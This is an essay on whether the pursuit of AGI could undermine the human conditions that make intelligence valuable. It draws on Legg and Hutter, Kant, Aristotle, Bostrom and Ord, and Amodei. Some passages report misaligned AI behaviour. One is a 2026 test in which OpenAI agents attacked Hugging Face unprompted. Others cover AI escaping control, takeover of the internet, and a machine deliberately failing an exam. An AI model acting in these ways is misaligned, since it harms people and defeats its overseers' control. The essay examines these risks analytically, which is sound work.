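# Can pursuing intelligence undermine the humanity it was meant to serve?

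## What the question asks, and what counts as a reversal

In the Greek myth, King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The wish came true, and he could not eat because his food turned to gold too. He had a good reason to want gold, since it can buy food and most other things, but that reason no longer held once he got his wish.

The same could happen with intelligence. People value it largely for what it does for them. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) lists among its achievements the end of smallpox and a rise in the human lifespan from roughly 30 years before agriculture to over 70 today. Major research organisations have made it their mission to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of human ability. Some hope to go on to build superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds human performance in almost every domain. The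 question is whether such a project could, by succeeding, wreck the conditions that made intelligence worth having. Those conditions are that people are alive, have a say in what happens to them, and can still use what the machines provide.

Kim, a professor at the South Korean university KAIST, applies the Midas story to AGI in *The bittersweet desire for intelligence*, a short newspaper column. The wishes are hard to object to (cure cancer, prevent wars, free everyone from work), but Kim worries that people could get the convenience and lose the capacity that gave it meaning. Kim argues by analogy and gives no grounds for thinking this outcome likely. Whether it is likely depends on what intelligence is, what sort of value it has, and what would have to happen for that value to reverse.

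### What "intelligence" means

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what ten psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common. In all of them, an individual deals with something outside itself. The references to success imply that the individual has a goal, and the emphasis on learning implies that it does not fully know its surroundings in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is any situation, task or problem it may face.

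They also turned the sentence into a formula. For each environment, they multiply the agent's expected performance V by 2 to the power of −K, where K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. They then add up the results, so simple environments count more than complicated ones. The total always lies between zero and one (Hutter, 2012, *Can Intelligence Explode?*).

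The formula does not depend on whose goals these are or whether they are worth achieving. Legg and Hutter require only that the agent have a goal, because without one its intelligence would be unobservable and make no practical difference. So a machine's score could rise while the people around it got less and less of what they wanted. This possibility makes the question worth asking, so the definition of intelligence should not rule it out.

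One rival definition comes close to doing that. Klotz objects to treating intelligence as a property that a system carries from one situation to another. He takes it to be a "thick evaluation" of how a system behaves in a particular situation. Philosophers call a concept thick when it both describes and judges, as "brave" does. On this account, to call a system intelligent is to judge that it handles a particular situation well, and no one can assess the value of intelligence "in the abstract". *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of the assumptions behind talk of AGI, draws on a similar account by Attard-Frost, for whom intelligence is cognitive performance that already has values built into it. The field has not settled on one meaning. Legg and Hutter collected more than 70 definitions, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still treats their own definition as one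 of several contenders.

The choice of definition affects the answer. Under a thick definition like Klotz's, someone could argue that a machine that ruined its surroundings had handled its situation badly and so was never intelligent. That argument would rule out harmful intelligence by definition. Klotz doesn't make it, and he thinks general intelligence is dangerous, but his definition allows it. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't, so whether intelligence does harm remains a question of fact. From here on, "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals across many kinds of situation.

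### Four kinds of value

Most people would say that exercise is good because it keeps them healthy. If so, exercise has *instrumental value*, the value a thing has as a means to something else. Enjoying an evening with a friend may be good for its own sake, which is called *final value*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the usual argument that some things must have final value: if every good thing got its goodness from something else, nothing would be good in the first place. Not everyone accepts this argument; the philosopher Monroe Beardsley held that all value derives from something else.

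A *conditional good* is good only while some further condition holds. Christine Korsgaard's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. Its owner may treasure it for its own sake, but only because it can also be used for cooking. Korsgaard thinks most goods are conditional (*Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, 1986). The value of means depends on ends, and the value of most ends depends on human needs and circumstances.

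An *unqualified good* is good in every circumstance and in any amount. Few things qualify. Immanuel Kant's candidate was a good will, which is still good when it achieves nothing, as when someone jumps into a river to save a stranger and fails. Klotz complains that people treat AGI as an unqualified good, a "holy grail" whose pursuit needs no further justification.

The frying pan example shows why asking whether intelligence is a means or an end is not enough. Many people love understanding for its own sake, and they are not confused. But a thing's final value can still depend on a condition, and the thing loses that value if the condition no longer holds. Only an unqualified good keeps its value under all conditions, and even then, pursuing it could make people lose other things they care about.

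Aristotle seems to have thought that some exercise of intelligence could be a good of that kind. On Korsgaard's reading, he believed that contemplation, the activity of understanding the world and its order, makes a human life worth choosing at all. Kant denied that contemplation could do this. Even if Aristotle was right, he was praising an activity that somebody engages in, and a machine that is very good at achieving goals need not engage in it.

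### The four steps of a reversal

A *reversal* is the case in which people pursue something of value successfully and, in doing so, damage the conditions of its worth so badly that further pursuit does net harm. It takes four steps:

1. People value a thing because some condition holds.
2. Pursuing the thing changes that condition.
3. Nothing corrects the change in time.
4. What people lose through the change outweighs what they gain from having more of the thing.

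A fishing fleet can go through all four. A bigger fleet is worth having because there are fish in the sea. As it grows, fewer fish survive to breed. If nobody limits the catch, each new boat eventually lowers the amount the whole fleet can land year after year.

Arguments about reversals often skip the third step, which is to show that the damage would go uncorrected. In Ovid's version of the Midas story, the god Bacchus lets the king wash away his golden touch in a river. Fishing quotas can likewise curb overfishing before a stock collapses. Anyone who predicts a reversal therefore has to explain why people would not notice the damage, or would notice and be unable to act.

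A reversal is easy to confuse with several related ideas. An ordinary side effect is a harm that does not reduce the value of the thing that causes it. Exhaust fumes damage lungs, but they do not make a car any worse at getting its driver to work. Congestion does, because each additional car makes driving less worthwhile, and if it gets bad enough, the result is a reversal. Diminishing returns are milder still, since a tenth pair of shoes adds less than the second did but does not make the other nine less useful. Bostrom and Ord's "reversal test", a check for bias in favour of the status quo, is unrelated despite its name.

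Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) points out that the regularity may have been real but dependent on the institutions in place when people gathered the data. In the popular version, which *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) repeats, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes people who push a metric so far that further optimisation does no good or does harm.

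Goodhart's cases sound much like reversals, but they go wrong in a different way. People optimise a stand-in for what they want, and the stand-in stops matching it. In Kim's example, someone asks an AGI to get rid of tedious office meetings, and it gets rid of the company. Midas had no such problem with measurement, because he wanted gold and got real gold.

Every reversal could be called a case of Goodhart's law, because if intelligence is only a means to human welfare, the amount of intelligence is a stand-in for welfare. I do not think this is wrong, exactly, but it obscures a practical difference.

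 The cure for a bad measure is a better measure. A perfect test of intelligence would leave a reversal exactly where it was.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked a related question about theories that give people aims, such as the theory that each person should make their own life go as well as possible. As Adams (1989) explains in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, a theory is self-defeating when following it, or trying to, is not the most effective way to achieve the aims it gives. The failure is indirect when it comes from trying, as when an insomniac's effort to fall asleep keeps them awake. It is direct when it comes from doing what the theory recommends, and collective when it appears only because everybody does so. The standard case of direct, collective failure is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other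 does. So both inform and serve seven years, when each would have served one year if both had stayed silent.

The prisoners got less freedom than they could have, but a year of it is worth as much to them as it was before. Midas, in contrast, got all the gold he asked for, and it lost its worth. The prisoners' dilemma can still help explain a reversal, because it is one reason nobody corrects the damage. A company or a country may see that the next advance will leave everyone worse off and press on anyway, since stopping alone would only leave it behind.

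Parfit did not think that indirect self-defeat had to count against a moral theory, but *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) argues that it does. A reversal supports a more modest conclusion, that people have a reason to stop at some point but no reason to regret having started.

### A worked example

The numbers below are made up for illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities. Let x be the amount of intelligence in the world and c(x) the share of it that still serves people. Welfare W is x times c(x). Suppose the share falls as intelligence grows, either in a straight line, c = 1 − x/10, or along a curve that levels off, c = 10/(10 + x).

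| Intelligence x | Straight line: share c | Straight line: welfare W | Levelling curve: share c | Levelling curve: welfare W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.83 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.56 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 5.0 |

The condition erodes in both cases, but only the straight line produces a reversal. Welfare there peaks at x = 5, and by x = 8 it has fallen back to its level at x = 2, even though people have four times the intelligence. They are still better off than they would be with no intelligence at all. Along the levelling curve, welfare keeps rising towards 10, but with diminishing returns.

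The cases differ in how much c falls when x rises by 1%. If c stays the same, a 1% rise in x raises welfare by about 1%. If c falls by less than 1%, welfare still rises, and if c falls by more, welfare falls. (In calculus, the slope of W is c + x·c′, which is positive as long as −x·c′/c is below 1.) On the straight line, a 1% rise in x cuts c by x/(10 − x) per cent, which is 0.67% at x = 4, 1% at x = 5 and 4% at x = 8. On the levelling curve, the cut is x/(10 + x) per cent, which never reaches 1%. Someone who predicts a reversal therefore has to show that intelligence erodes something people need and that the erosion eventually outpaces the gain in percentage terms.

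The example makes the favourable assumption that intelligence which no longer serves people is idle. Suppose instead that each unit of it does as much harm as a serving unit does good, so that W = x(2c − 1). The straight line now peaks at 2.5 and reaches zero at 5. The levelling curve, which had looked safe, peaks at about 4.1 and reaches zero at 10. The result therefore depends heavily on whether intelligence that has stopped serving people is idle or harms them.

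Hutter shows with chess programs that relabelling a scale can turn a score approaching 1 into a score approaching infinity. Relabelling x would likewise change the number at which welfare peaks, but it would not remove the peak. The shape of a curve also doesn't show where anyone stands on it. Kovarik and colleagues make a similar point about what they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, the hypothesis that virtually any goal would end in human extinction if an optimiser pursued it to the extreme. They leave open whether the hypothesis is true, and they distinguish it from any estimate of how much optimisation a disaster would take.

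The curves also leave out the third step, correction. They make c depend only on x, but laws, habits and better engineering could raise c at any level of intelligence. If people at x = 8 on the straight line restored c from 0.2 to 0.6, welfare would rise from 1.6 to 4.8. The argument is about whether they could do this soon enough.

There are four main ways c could fall. AI systems could pursue aims of their own, so that more of their ability goes into things nobody asked for. People could lose abilities by leaving the thinking to machines, including the abilities they need to judge or use what the machines produce, which is close to Kim's worry. People could also lose bargaining power, since employers and governments that no longer need their work have less reason to share the proceeds. Finally, destructive power could grow faster than our ability to protect against it, even if every machine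 obeyed. Klotz argues from the evolutionary record that general intelligence endangers the species that has it, and expects even a well-aligned AGI to inherit the problem.

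## The view that more intelligence is better

A person can take all four of these dangers seriously and still think that more intelligence is the best hope of dealing with them. Money or strength helps with some problems, but intelligence helps people work out what the problem is, even when they recently created it themselves. Klotz, who ultimately rejects this view, calls intelligence a "meta-capability" because those who have it can acquire capabilities they lack. People evolved on the African savannah and now live in deserts, on tundra and on ocean islands because they worked out how to make clothes, boats and farms. Klotz also cites Sol and colleagues, who found that bird species with relatively large brains die at lower rates in the wild.

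Defenders of this view can accept that some inventions do harm. Chemists invented the refrigerants that thinned the ozone layer, but other chemists discovered the problem in 1974, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut back the refrigerants. If people generally get better at repairing damage as fast as they get better at causing it, a reversal stops at its third step, because somebody corrects the change in time. Kant objects that talents of the mind do harm when a bad will directs them, but the argument still holds as long as repair stays ahead of the damage.

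### The last invention

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, made an extreme version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

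Good added the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to an article in Gizmodo, people who quote him usually leave this out. They also leave out his opening sentence, where he claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Good's proviso has people learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, instead of working it out before they switch it on. This makes sense only if the machine is already on our side, and nothing in Good's definition implies that it would be. Good (1962) had already worried about control, and thought that there should eventually be only one of these "futuristic oracles", under the United Nations, in case several came into conflict.

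An intelligence explosion is also less certain than I. J. Good thought. A machine could be twice as good at design as its makers, but the next improvement could be three times as hard to make. The speed of progress depends on what the work needs besides intelligence.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tries to identify what is needed besides intelligence. He imagines AI systems that outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work on their own for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

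In economics, the marginal return to labour or land is how much one more unit adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei applies this idea to intelligence and lists five things that could limit how much more of it adds. Experiments take time, because cells grow at their own speed. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, which has too few measurements to choose between its many theories. Some systems are chaotic, and greater intelligence would not make them predictable much further ahead. People and their laws prevent some things from being done, sometimes for good reasons. The laws of physics cannot be broken. Amodei expects intelligent machines to get round many of these limits eventually, for instance by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals.

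Amodei's best case is biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck. Well-funded laboratories might explain some of this, though Amodei says that many of the successful projects were scrappy side ventures. Many discoveries also come later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. The tenfold figure is an informed guess, and Amodei, a former biologist, presents it as one.

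Benjamin Jones turned Amodei's phrase into a model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). A research project consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. Machines do a share γ of the tasks and people do the rest. On the machines' tasks, a dollar buys C times as much work from a machine as from a person. If machines start out as cost-effective as people, Jones's solution implies that improving them speeds up research by a factor of (γC^(−a) + 1 − γ)^(−1/a). The number a lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when a weak task holds up the others more. The table sets a at 0.5, purely for illustration.

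| Machines' cost advantage C | Speed-up if machines do half the tasks | Speed-up if machines do nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 27.7 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 100 |

If machines do half the research tasks, even unlimited ability only quadruples the pace of research, because people still have to do the other half. Benjamin Jones also shows that the gains diminish as machines improve. A 1% improvement in the machines speeds up research in proportion to their share of the budget, so by 0.5% if they take half of it, and that share shrinks as they get better.

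Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a bolder claim in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay. He wrote that steady increases in intelligence raise social and economic value super-exponentially. He offers this as an observation and doesn't derive it. The claim could be true even though returns diminish down each column of the table, because a more intelligent machine may also take over more of the tasks. Going from half of the tasks to nine-tenths raises the ceiling from 4 to 100.

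In these calculations the return to intelligence can fall towards zero but never below it, because they leave out misaligned systems, whose goals or behaviour differ from what their makers and users intend. The limits Amodei describes give something like the levelling curve of the worked example, but they apply to a machine that is trying to do what people want. With a misaligned system, he says, "we're back to talking about risks".

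### Do clever people benefit their neighbours?

Economists have some evidence on whether a person's intelligence benefits other people. PhilGoetz's *Intelligence as a bad* (2012), a post on the web forum LessWrong, suggested that intelligence might be like pollution, which benefits whoever produces it but harms everyone else. The post discussed a simulation in which small neural networks played repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and PhilGoetz interpreted the results as showing that the more intelligent networks cooperated less. One commenter replied that the data on humans make intelligence look more like vaccination, which also protects other people. Another pointed out that players in such games cannot invent anything, and that inventions account for most of the ways intelligent people have benefited others.

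The best-known figures on humans come from Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann, who compared economic growth in 50 countries between 1960 and 2000. Where pupils scored one standard deviation higher on international maths and science tests, income per head grew about two percentage points a year faster. Over 40 years, that would make a country roughly twice as rich as it would otherwise have been.

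According to the economist Garett Jones, one extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher wages for a person but roughly 6% higher output per head for a country. He thinks most of the gap consists of benefits to others. In an abstract discussed by LessWrong commenters, he argues that people in higher-scoring countries save more, cooperate more, support market-friendly policies and can run fragile production processes in which one mistake ruins the product.

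Neither correlation shows what causes what. Rich countries have better food, health care and schools, all of which raise test scores, and good government could raise both scores and incomes. The national IQ figures are also poor, because many rest on small, unrepresentative samples and researchers filled some gaps by guessing from neighbouring countries. Hanushek and Woessmann have better test data, and they tried to isolate the effect of skills by studying immigrants to the United States. Immigrants who had gone to school in high-scoring countries earned more, while those who came from the same countries but went to American schools did not. This is decent evidence that schools build skills that employers pay for, but it is little evidence that those skills benefit anyone besides the workers who earn the higher wages.

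Better skills seem likely to cause some growth, and some of it probably reaches other people, though it is unclear how much. All of this evidence is also about people, who live under shared laws and need one another's cooperation.

### Understanding for its own sake

Intelligence would be worth something even if it never raised anyone's income. Aristotle believed this about contemplation, and John Stuart Mill thought that people who know both mental and bodily pleasures will not give up the mental ones, even when these leave them less content. The contemporary philosopher Thomas Hurka tries to say which knowledge is worth most. Knowing a law of physics is worth far more than knowing how many grains of sand lie on a beach, because the law explains so much else. Klotz accepts that intelligence makes such goods possible, and remarks that nobody could argue against the value of intelligence without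 using it.

But understanding, like contemplation, requires someone to do it. A machine that proves a theorem adds to this good when people follow the proof, so the argument supports increasing human intelligence more clearly than it supports building intelligent machines.

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) imagine a safe and affordable treatment that could make people more intelligent. Many critics expect it to make things worse, with more boredom, fiercer competition and better weapons. Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one.

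They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. The researchers offered everyone six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable power, 60.2% chose to keep what they had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable supply. In the group with less reliable power, 58.3% chose to keep what they had, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable supply.

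The reversal test is a way of catching this bias:

1. Someone thinks that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether lowering it would have good ones.
3. If the answer is no, that person must believe that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small step in either direction makes things worse.
4. Ask why. Few points on a curve are peaks, so it would be quite a coincidence if we were standing on one.
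5. If no good reason is forthcoming, suspect status quo bias.

Some people pass at the second step. Michael Sandel, who opposes the genetic enhancement of children, seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like, so he can consistently welcome less of it.

Bostrom and Ord allow that somebody could have a good answer at the fourth step, and they consider four. One is that natural selection would have weeded out worse proportions. This works well for the size of the heart but badly for the brain, because bigger brains required scarce food and made births dangerous for our ancestors, whereas we have supermarkets and caesarean sections. Another answer is that changing over would be too difficult to be worthwhile, which may be why the United States is right to keep its miles and pounds. But people would have to rewrite the school curriculum for cleverer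 children only once, and the benefits would last.

The answer based on risk is that the possible losses exceed the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord reply that unforeseen consequences can also be good, and that cleverer people might prevent pandemics and other disasters. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu object that cleverer people could also cause disasters more easily. The last answer relies on ethical views that we should benefit only people who will exist whatever we decide. Someone with such a view may see no reason to bring cleverer children into the world, or to change existing people so much that they become different people. Bostrom and Ord reply that people alive today would benefit if a more capable generation looked after them in old age.

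They conclude that none of the four succeeds against enhancing intelligence, and add a *double reversal test* to support this. Suppose a poison that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply and nobody can remove it. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, and surely people should take it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and if nobody does anything, everyone will end up cleverer than they were before the accident. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to prevent this. A person who refuses to do so has already weighed the transition costs, the risks and the other objections. It is then hard to explain why people who had never drunk the poison should refuse the same therapy, which would leave them in the same state.

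The argument works well against people who think higher intelligence is bad in itself, or bad for reasons they can't name. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked one way to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought.

### From people to machines

The test seems weak when applied to superintelligent machines. At the second step, an opponent can say that less machine intelligence than we have now would be fine, or better. The opponent doesn't have to think the present level is ideal, either. In the worked example, someone at x = 4 on the straight line should welcome a step to 5 and refuse a leap to 8, and would not be biased in doing so. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a note that their test is less definite for very large changes, since a longer stretch of the curve is more likely to contain a peak.

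The story about the water also changes if the remedy is a machine. Suppose the poisoned townspeople build machines to do the thinking they can no longer manage. When the poison disappears, they would be foolish to scrap machines that had worked well for years. But nobody has those years of evidence when deciding whether to build the machines.

The larger difference is who gets the intelligence. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen music, humour or literature, and would have missed a great deal by voting no. In this story, though, the tribe itself becomes more intelligent, whereas cattle were around when human intelligence arose but did not gain it themselves.

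The cattle example comes from a comment on *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a LessWrong post in which a writer on AI risk describes his youthful faith in intelligence. The commenter, TGGP, imagined a cow concluding that superintelligence must bring "supermorality" just as the slaughterer's bolt enters its brain. Yudkowsky dismissed this as a surface analogy. Another commenter, JimmyH, then spelled out the underlying argument. The cow reasons that because intelligence helps it get what it wants, a much greater intelligence must get it much more. But the greater intelligence belongs to people, who use it to get what they want, including beef.

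Somebody else replied that cattle have benefited from humans, since there are hundreds of millions of them. Their numbers show that cattle genes have spread, but that doesn't help the animals we slaughter. Another commenter expected people to outlaw slaughter once they can grow steak in vats, so more intelligence would eventually save the cattle. This is the repair argument again, and most cows will have been slaughtered by then.

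The analogy is weak in one respect, because cattle did not make us, whereas people build and train AI systems and can try to give them aims that include human welfare. If that works, we are in a better position than the cattle were. The objection therefore doesn't show that intelligent machines would treat us badly, but it does refute the inference that because human intelligence has been good for humans, any greater intelligence would be too.

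### Amodei asks for a slower pace

Amodei has become less confident that people can keep up. In January 2026, he wrote that it was "deeply unclear" whether our institutions are mature enough for the power they are about to receive (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly.

Amodei gives two reasons. AI systems have begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and he fears that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. He also points to a test in July 2026 during which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over much of the internet. That forecast is a guess about how fast AI abilities will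 grow.

Amodei proposes that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He says he isn't asking anyone to halt training. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then, but that they can from today's models. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* (2026), he wants to spend the extra time on alignment, testing, more careful operations and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

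This adds a condition to his earlier case without changing the benefits he describes. He still believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Half of the condition was already there in 2024, when he set misaligned systems aside, and the new half concerns time.

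Amodei has moved further from Good, who counted on machines designing better machines. He now says that developers should pursue this "very carefully, if at all", and in November he proposed legal speed limits to prevent machines from taking over the process completely.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that the right choices can make the risks very small. The complaint matters because Amodei says he would stop if he thought this claim was false. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so its chief executive should not set the pace. That is a good reason for someone else to set it, but the current pace could still be too fast.

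The politics may be harder to overcome than either objection. Rival companies welcomed the proposal, but Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back. Amodei's first reason for not pausing is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If they refuse to slow down, that reason also counts against slowing down without them.

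## The view that intelligence is good only on conditions

The case for more intelligence depends on people repairing damage as fast as it occurs, and that requires someone who wants to repair it. The chemists who discovered that refrigerants were damaging the ozone layer could have kept quiet or sold their silence to the manufacturers with exactly the same knowledge. Critics have long argued that intelligence is worth having only if some other condition is met, though they disagree about what that condition is.

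### A good will

Immanuel Kant held that whether intelligence is good depends on the character of the person using it. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, better known as the *Groundwork*, he argues that only a good will is good without qualification. Intelligence, wit and judgement come first in his list of things that fall short of this, ahead of courage and perseverance. He grants that they are desirable in many respects, but adds that they can become "extremely bad and mischievous" if the will that uses them is not good.

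Kant can show that intelligence is not an unqualified good by pointing to one kind of case in which more of it makes things worse. For example, if a fraudster takes a course in accounting, his victims lose more money. Kant does not have to claim that such cases are common.

A defender of intelligence can therefore accept everything Kant says about it and still want more of it, if they think that most people mean well and that the rest can't do too much damage. Suppose that a share c of intelligence serves good wills, and that each unit serving bad wills does h times as much harm as a unit serving good wills does good. More intelligence then helps as long as c stays above h/(1 + h). If h is 1, as in the harsher version of the worked example, people with good wills need more than half of the intelligence. If h is 9, they need more than nine-tenths.

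Good intentions can also do harm. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, compares a person with good natural dispositions but no reason to a strong body that moves without sight and stumbles badly. Kant would answer that a good will stays good however bad its results. That may be the right way to judge a person, but a well-meaning doctor who mixes up the doses can still harm the patient. If we are asking what makes people's lives go well, a good will is also good only on certain conditions, and intelligence is one of them.

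Kant's objection does not amount to a reversal either. He supplies the first step by making the value of intelligence depend on a good will, but pursuing intelligence, for example by studying for a degree, does not obviously make anyone's will worse.

Machines could make more intelligence available to people with bad wills without making anyone's will worse. Human intelligence comes with a human character. A crooked banker who needs a clever scheme has to find a clever accomplice, and some of the people he asks will refuse. An obedient machine gives the scheme to whoever is using it. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, which partly restores this check. But if the refusals fail, people with bad wills could use a growing share of the world's intelligence.

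### Valued for its own sake, on a condition

Kant describes intelligence as something a will uses, but people also love understanding for its own sake. Being loved in this way does not make understanding unconditionally good, just as it does not make the enamelled frying pan unconditionally good.

Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, explains why. One of her distinctions is the familiar one between ends and means. The other is about where a thing gets its goodness, from itself or from something else. Philosophers traditionally ran the two together. As *A Distinction in Value* (1999) describes their reasoning, to value something for its own sake just is to value it for the properties it has in itself. Korsgaard, Shelly Kagan and John O'Neill all disagree. Crossing the two distinctions gives four cases:

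| | Good in itself | Good because of something else |
|---|---|---|
| Valued as an end | A good will, according to Kant | A keepsake |
| Valued as a means | A good will, to an employer who wants honest staff | A bus ticket |

*Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a blog post, gives mementos as an example of things that, like the frying pan, are good as ends but only on some condition. A man may treasure his late mother's broken watch for its own sake, but only because it was hers.

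Korsgaard thinks that conflating the distinctions distorts our account of ordinary pleasures. If a song's goodness depends on people enjoying it, the traditional view makes the song a mere means to enjoyment, no different in kind from a pill with the same effect. On Korsgaard's view, people can love the song itself, even though it would be worth nothing if nobody enjoyed it. People may well be able to value understanding for itself in the same way, even if its worth depends on conditions.

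Korsgaard finds the opposing view in G. E. Moore, who kept the two distinctions apart but held that whatever is good as an end has its goodness in itself. He denied that people's interest in something could make it good as an end. Kant thought it could, and Korsgaard argues against Moore.

Machines might go on proving theorems after everyone who could care about a theorem had died. The knowledge they stored could still be good if, as Moore held, final goodness lies in the thing itself, but not if goodness comes from the interest somebody takes in it. It is hard to see what evidence could settle which view is right, and people's intuitions differ. Defenders of the succession view, on which it would be acceptable or good for more intelligent machines to take humanity's place, need either Moore to be right or the machines themselves to care about the theorems.

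Even Moore's answer would support only the value of knowledge, or of whatever else turned out to be good in itself. It would not make the ability to achieve goals an unqualified good, because the machines on the empty planet could use the same ability to count grains of sand.

*Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* raises a further question about whose sake we ultimately value something for. A thing may have final value and still matter because of what it contributes to something larger. Understanding could be good in this way because it makes the life of the person who understands go better. Our concern would then ultimately be for the person, and it would make little sense to sacrifice people for more understanding.

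### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Kant puts the missing condition outside the intellect, in the will. Aristotle thinks that one excellence of the intellect, practical wisdom, already includes it. He distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to find and do whatever will achieve a goal one has set. We praise cleverness if the goal is noble and call it "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. Cleverness is close to intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense.

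Practical wisdom is the capacity to act well in matters of human good and harm. It requires cleverness, but also moral virtue, because "virtue makes us aim at the right mark" and practical wisdom lets us find the means.

Aristotle argues that cleverness is not enough to work out which goal is right, because reasoning about what to do starts from a belief about what is best, and vice distorts this belief in particular. A man ruined by pleasure can still judge whether the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but he can no longer see what is worth doing. He may therefore deliberate correctly, get exactly what he wanted, and end up with "a great evil".

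Deliberate mistakes also show how skill differs from practical wisdom. A pianist who plays a wrong note on purpose is a better pianist than one who cannot help it, but a person who hurts a friend on purpose is less wise than one who does it by accident. By this test, intelligence as Legg and Hutter define it is a skill, because a machine that fails an exam on purpose may be more intelligent than one that fails because the questions are too hard.

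The best reply to Aristotle is that he describes a poor sort of intelligence, and that real intelligence includes wisdom. Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence lists "general wisdom" among the fields in which it would far exceed the best human brains. So, as with a thick definition of intelligence, a machine that wrecked the world through folly would not count as superintelligent.

Stephen Hawking and three other scientists relied on a similarly broad idea when they claimed in a 2014 article that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) objects that this is true only if "intelligence" covers every human talent. Francis Galton, who tried to prove that genius is hereditary, thought that achievement also required zeal and hard work. The psychologist Ian Deary says that intelligence tests do not measure wisdom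 or altruism.

So the reply makes this a dispute about the definition of intelligence. People can define it broadly enough to include wisdom, provided they don't promise benefits using that definition and report progress using a narrower one. A developer who announces a more intelligent machine would then have to show that it is wiser, and a higher score in mathematics or programming does not show that. (Aristotle remarks that young people can be fine mathematicians but are not thought to be practically wise, because wisdom takes experience.) If intelligence instead means what the tests measure, developers can show that machines have more of it, but it may do harm.

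Whether machines that get better at achieving goals also tend to acquire better goals is an empirical question. If the orthogonality thesis is right, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so nobody can count on this tendency.

Wisdom might not be enough to protect us. Aristotle points out that what is healthy or good differs between people and fish, so there is no single practical wisdom about the good of all animals, just as there is no single medicine for them all. If machines had a good of their own, a machine that was practically wise in his sense would understand what was good for machines. Anyone who hopes to benefit from its wisdom has to assume that it would also understand our good and care about it.

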